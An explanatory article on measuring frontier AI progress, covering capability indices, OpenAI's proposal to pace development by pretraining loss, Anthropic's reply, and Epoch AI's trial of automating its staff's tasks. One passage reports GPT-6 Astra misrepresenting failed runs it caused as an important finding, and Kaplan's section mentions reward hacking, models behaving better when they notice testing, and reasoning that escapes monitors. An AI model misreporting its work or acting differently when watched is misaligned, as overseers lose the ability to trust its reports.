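The third reason implies that productivity has a weak effect on progress. If a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace of progress, and each doubling of productivity has the same proportional effect, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. The reliability of this estimate depends on a survey by Anthropic. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says there is almost no public information about how Anthropic ran the survey or how much it trusts the result.

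Outside evidence supports a large gain by Mythos Preview in at least one field, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working cyberattack. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing such attacks.

The next Claude models didn't settle whether the general rise was a jump or an acceleration. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview, according to later Anthropic figures quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the Mythos Preview result. But Opus 4.7 and, in May, Opus 4.8 were both weaker than Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026), so their scores can't show how fast the record is rising.

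### Fable 5.2 and the public trend

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with an ECI of 174, 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Its score was also 6 points above Epoch AI's September forecast for that week.

Fable 5.2's lead over the forecast is probably overstated, because Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 since Lee reported it in September. If refits and new results raised the scores of all the strongest models by that much, only about half of the lead remains. Bogaart and colleagues still place Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which they calculated without Astra, but caution that it is only one data point. Its score has also changed since then. In early December, a commenter on Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, quoted Epoch AI's value at the time as 173.

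One score above the line could reflect a jump, an acceleration or luck, but a second from another developer in the same month makes luck less likely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, is one of the two models at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). But the two scores could share errors. For example, if Epoch AI's fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, both scores will be too high.

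Two models are also too few to estimate the slope well. If they came out eight weeks apart, each with the usual scatter of 1.2 points, the slope between them would have a standard error of 11 points a year, almost as large as the trend of 14.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't require benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare how well their models predict text before any further training.

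The measure is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model reads text that it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next:

loss = −(average of log p)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI measures the loss on its internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

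Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. In his view, loss covers a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks do, and can signal abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is when some of the risks may appear.

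Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He also published Anthropic's losses and AECI values. The table gives some of these figures, taken from 机器之心's Chinese account of the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses can be compared only within one company.

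| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model (August 2026) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
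| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (September 2026) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The AECI values suggest that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the score rose 9.5 points in about five months, or 23 points a year, compared with roughly 14 before Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, later models should have returned to the old pace. The 23-point figure is rough, since an error of 2 points in the 9.5-point rise would change it by about 5 points a year. The public index rose even faster between the same two models, but Epoch AI changed its method in between, and the two indices share much of their data.

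A plot of release dates can also miss much of the progress in unreleased models. In September, Anthropic already had a model that outscored Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Lifland pointed out that the newest internal model's lead over Fable 5.2 is about as large as the gain from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. A commenter replied that this was on trend, but the commenter's trend line ran through those two Opus models and is much steeper than the trend before Mythos Preview.

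### What each measure would miss

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the AECI. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Loss and the AECI sometimes rank even Anthropic's recent models differently. For example, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower AECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

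OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Loss would therefore have missed the jump in capability that reasoning models brought in 2024. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki's own article acknowledges part of the reason, which is that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

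The disagreement went the other way in 2026. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of the year, without a similar speedup in the ECI. A given drop in loss may bring less capability than it used to, or the models may have gained abilities that the benchmarks are too easy or too narrow to detect. OpenAI links a loss of about 0.76 to the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics, which fits the second explanation, since a benchmark of problems with known answers can't measure research. But the loss didn't predict those results either. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss.

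The loss curve may also contain measurement errors. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss even if the model predicts equally well. The sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of its training data drift from that of the test text. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't buy a model for its loss. To make an index score look worse, the developer would have to sell a weaker model or report false results.

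That argument works best for an index with a fixed, public set of benchmarks. A developer that calculates its own index from private benchmarks could also lower a model's score by adding tests the model does badly on. Anthropic's warning about benchmark selection suggests the effect could be large. Outsiders couldn't check it without the data.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss could make AI less safe, because developers would put smaller base models through heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to seek a high score by bad means. As evidence that larger base models behave better, he compares four models that went through similar later training. Their misbehaviour scores in an automated audit, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for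 Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2, the best-behaved of the four, was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour. He also concedes that models with a lower loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, but he expects the models that monitor them to improve at the same time.

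Training compute, which some laws use to decide which models to regulate, has become less informative than either measure. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less training compute than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Kaplan thinks better methods could keep a developer at the frontier without any single training run crossing that threshold.

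He proposes combining several measures. Loss would remain as an early warning, alongside a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a figure for how much of that research AI already does. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one.

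The combination makes sense because the two main measures fail at different times. Loss is available early but misses gains from later training. An index includes those gains but can't be calculated until the model has finished training and been tested on enough hard benchmarks. By then, a developer could already be using the model for research.

### Can the top models do Epoch AI's work?

The benchmarks in an index mostly use tasks that are easy to grade. To see how models do on ordinary work, Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, in October, when six models were given 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would.

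*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. A task counts as ready to automate only if a model meets all the criteria, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of the work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

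Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly presented those failures as an important finding about the models' capabilities.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports that none of the six met the employee standard, even though those two had the highest ECI scores of any model.

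This is consistent with the index, since the October leaders were also near the top of the ECI. The index therefore gave a reasonable idea of which models would do best on unfamiliar work. It can't show whether the best models meet an employee's standard, because a value of 174 is a position relative to other models and no point on the scale marks that standard. The evidence is also limited to a few tasks at one research organization. Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score down.

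An all-or-nothing standard can turn steady progress into a sudden change, as it can in long tasks where every step must go right. If a task has ten independent criteria, a model that meets each one 65% of the time meets all ten on about 1% of tasks, and raising that rate to 95% raises the share to 60%. The amount of work that people can hand over could therefore rise sharply while the index keeps rising at its usual rate.
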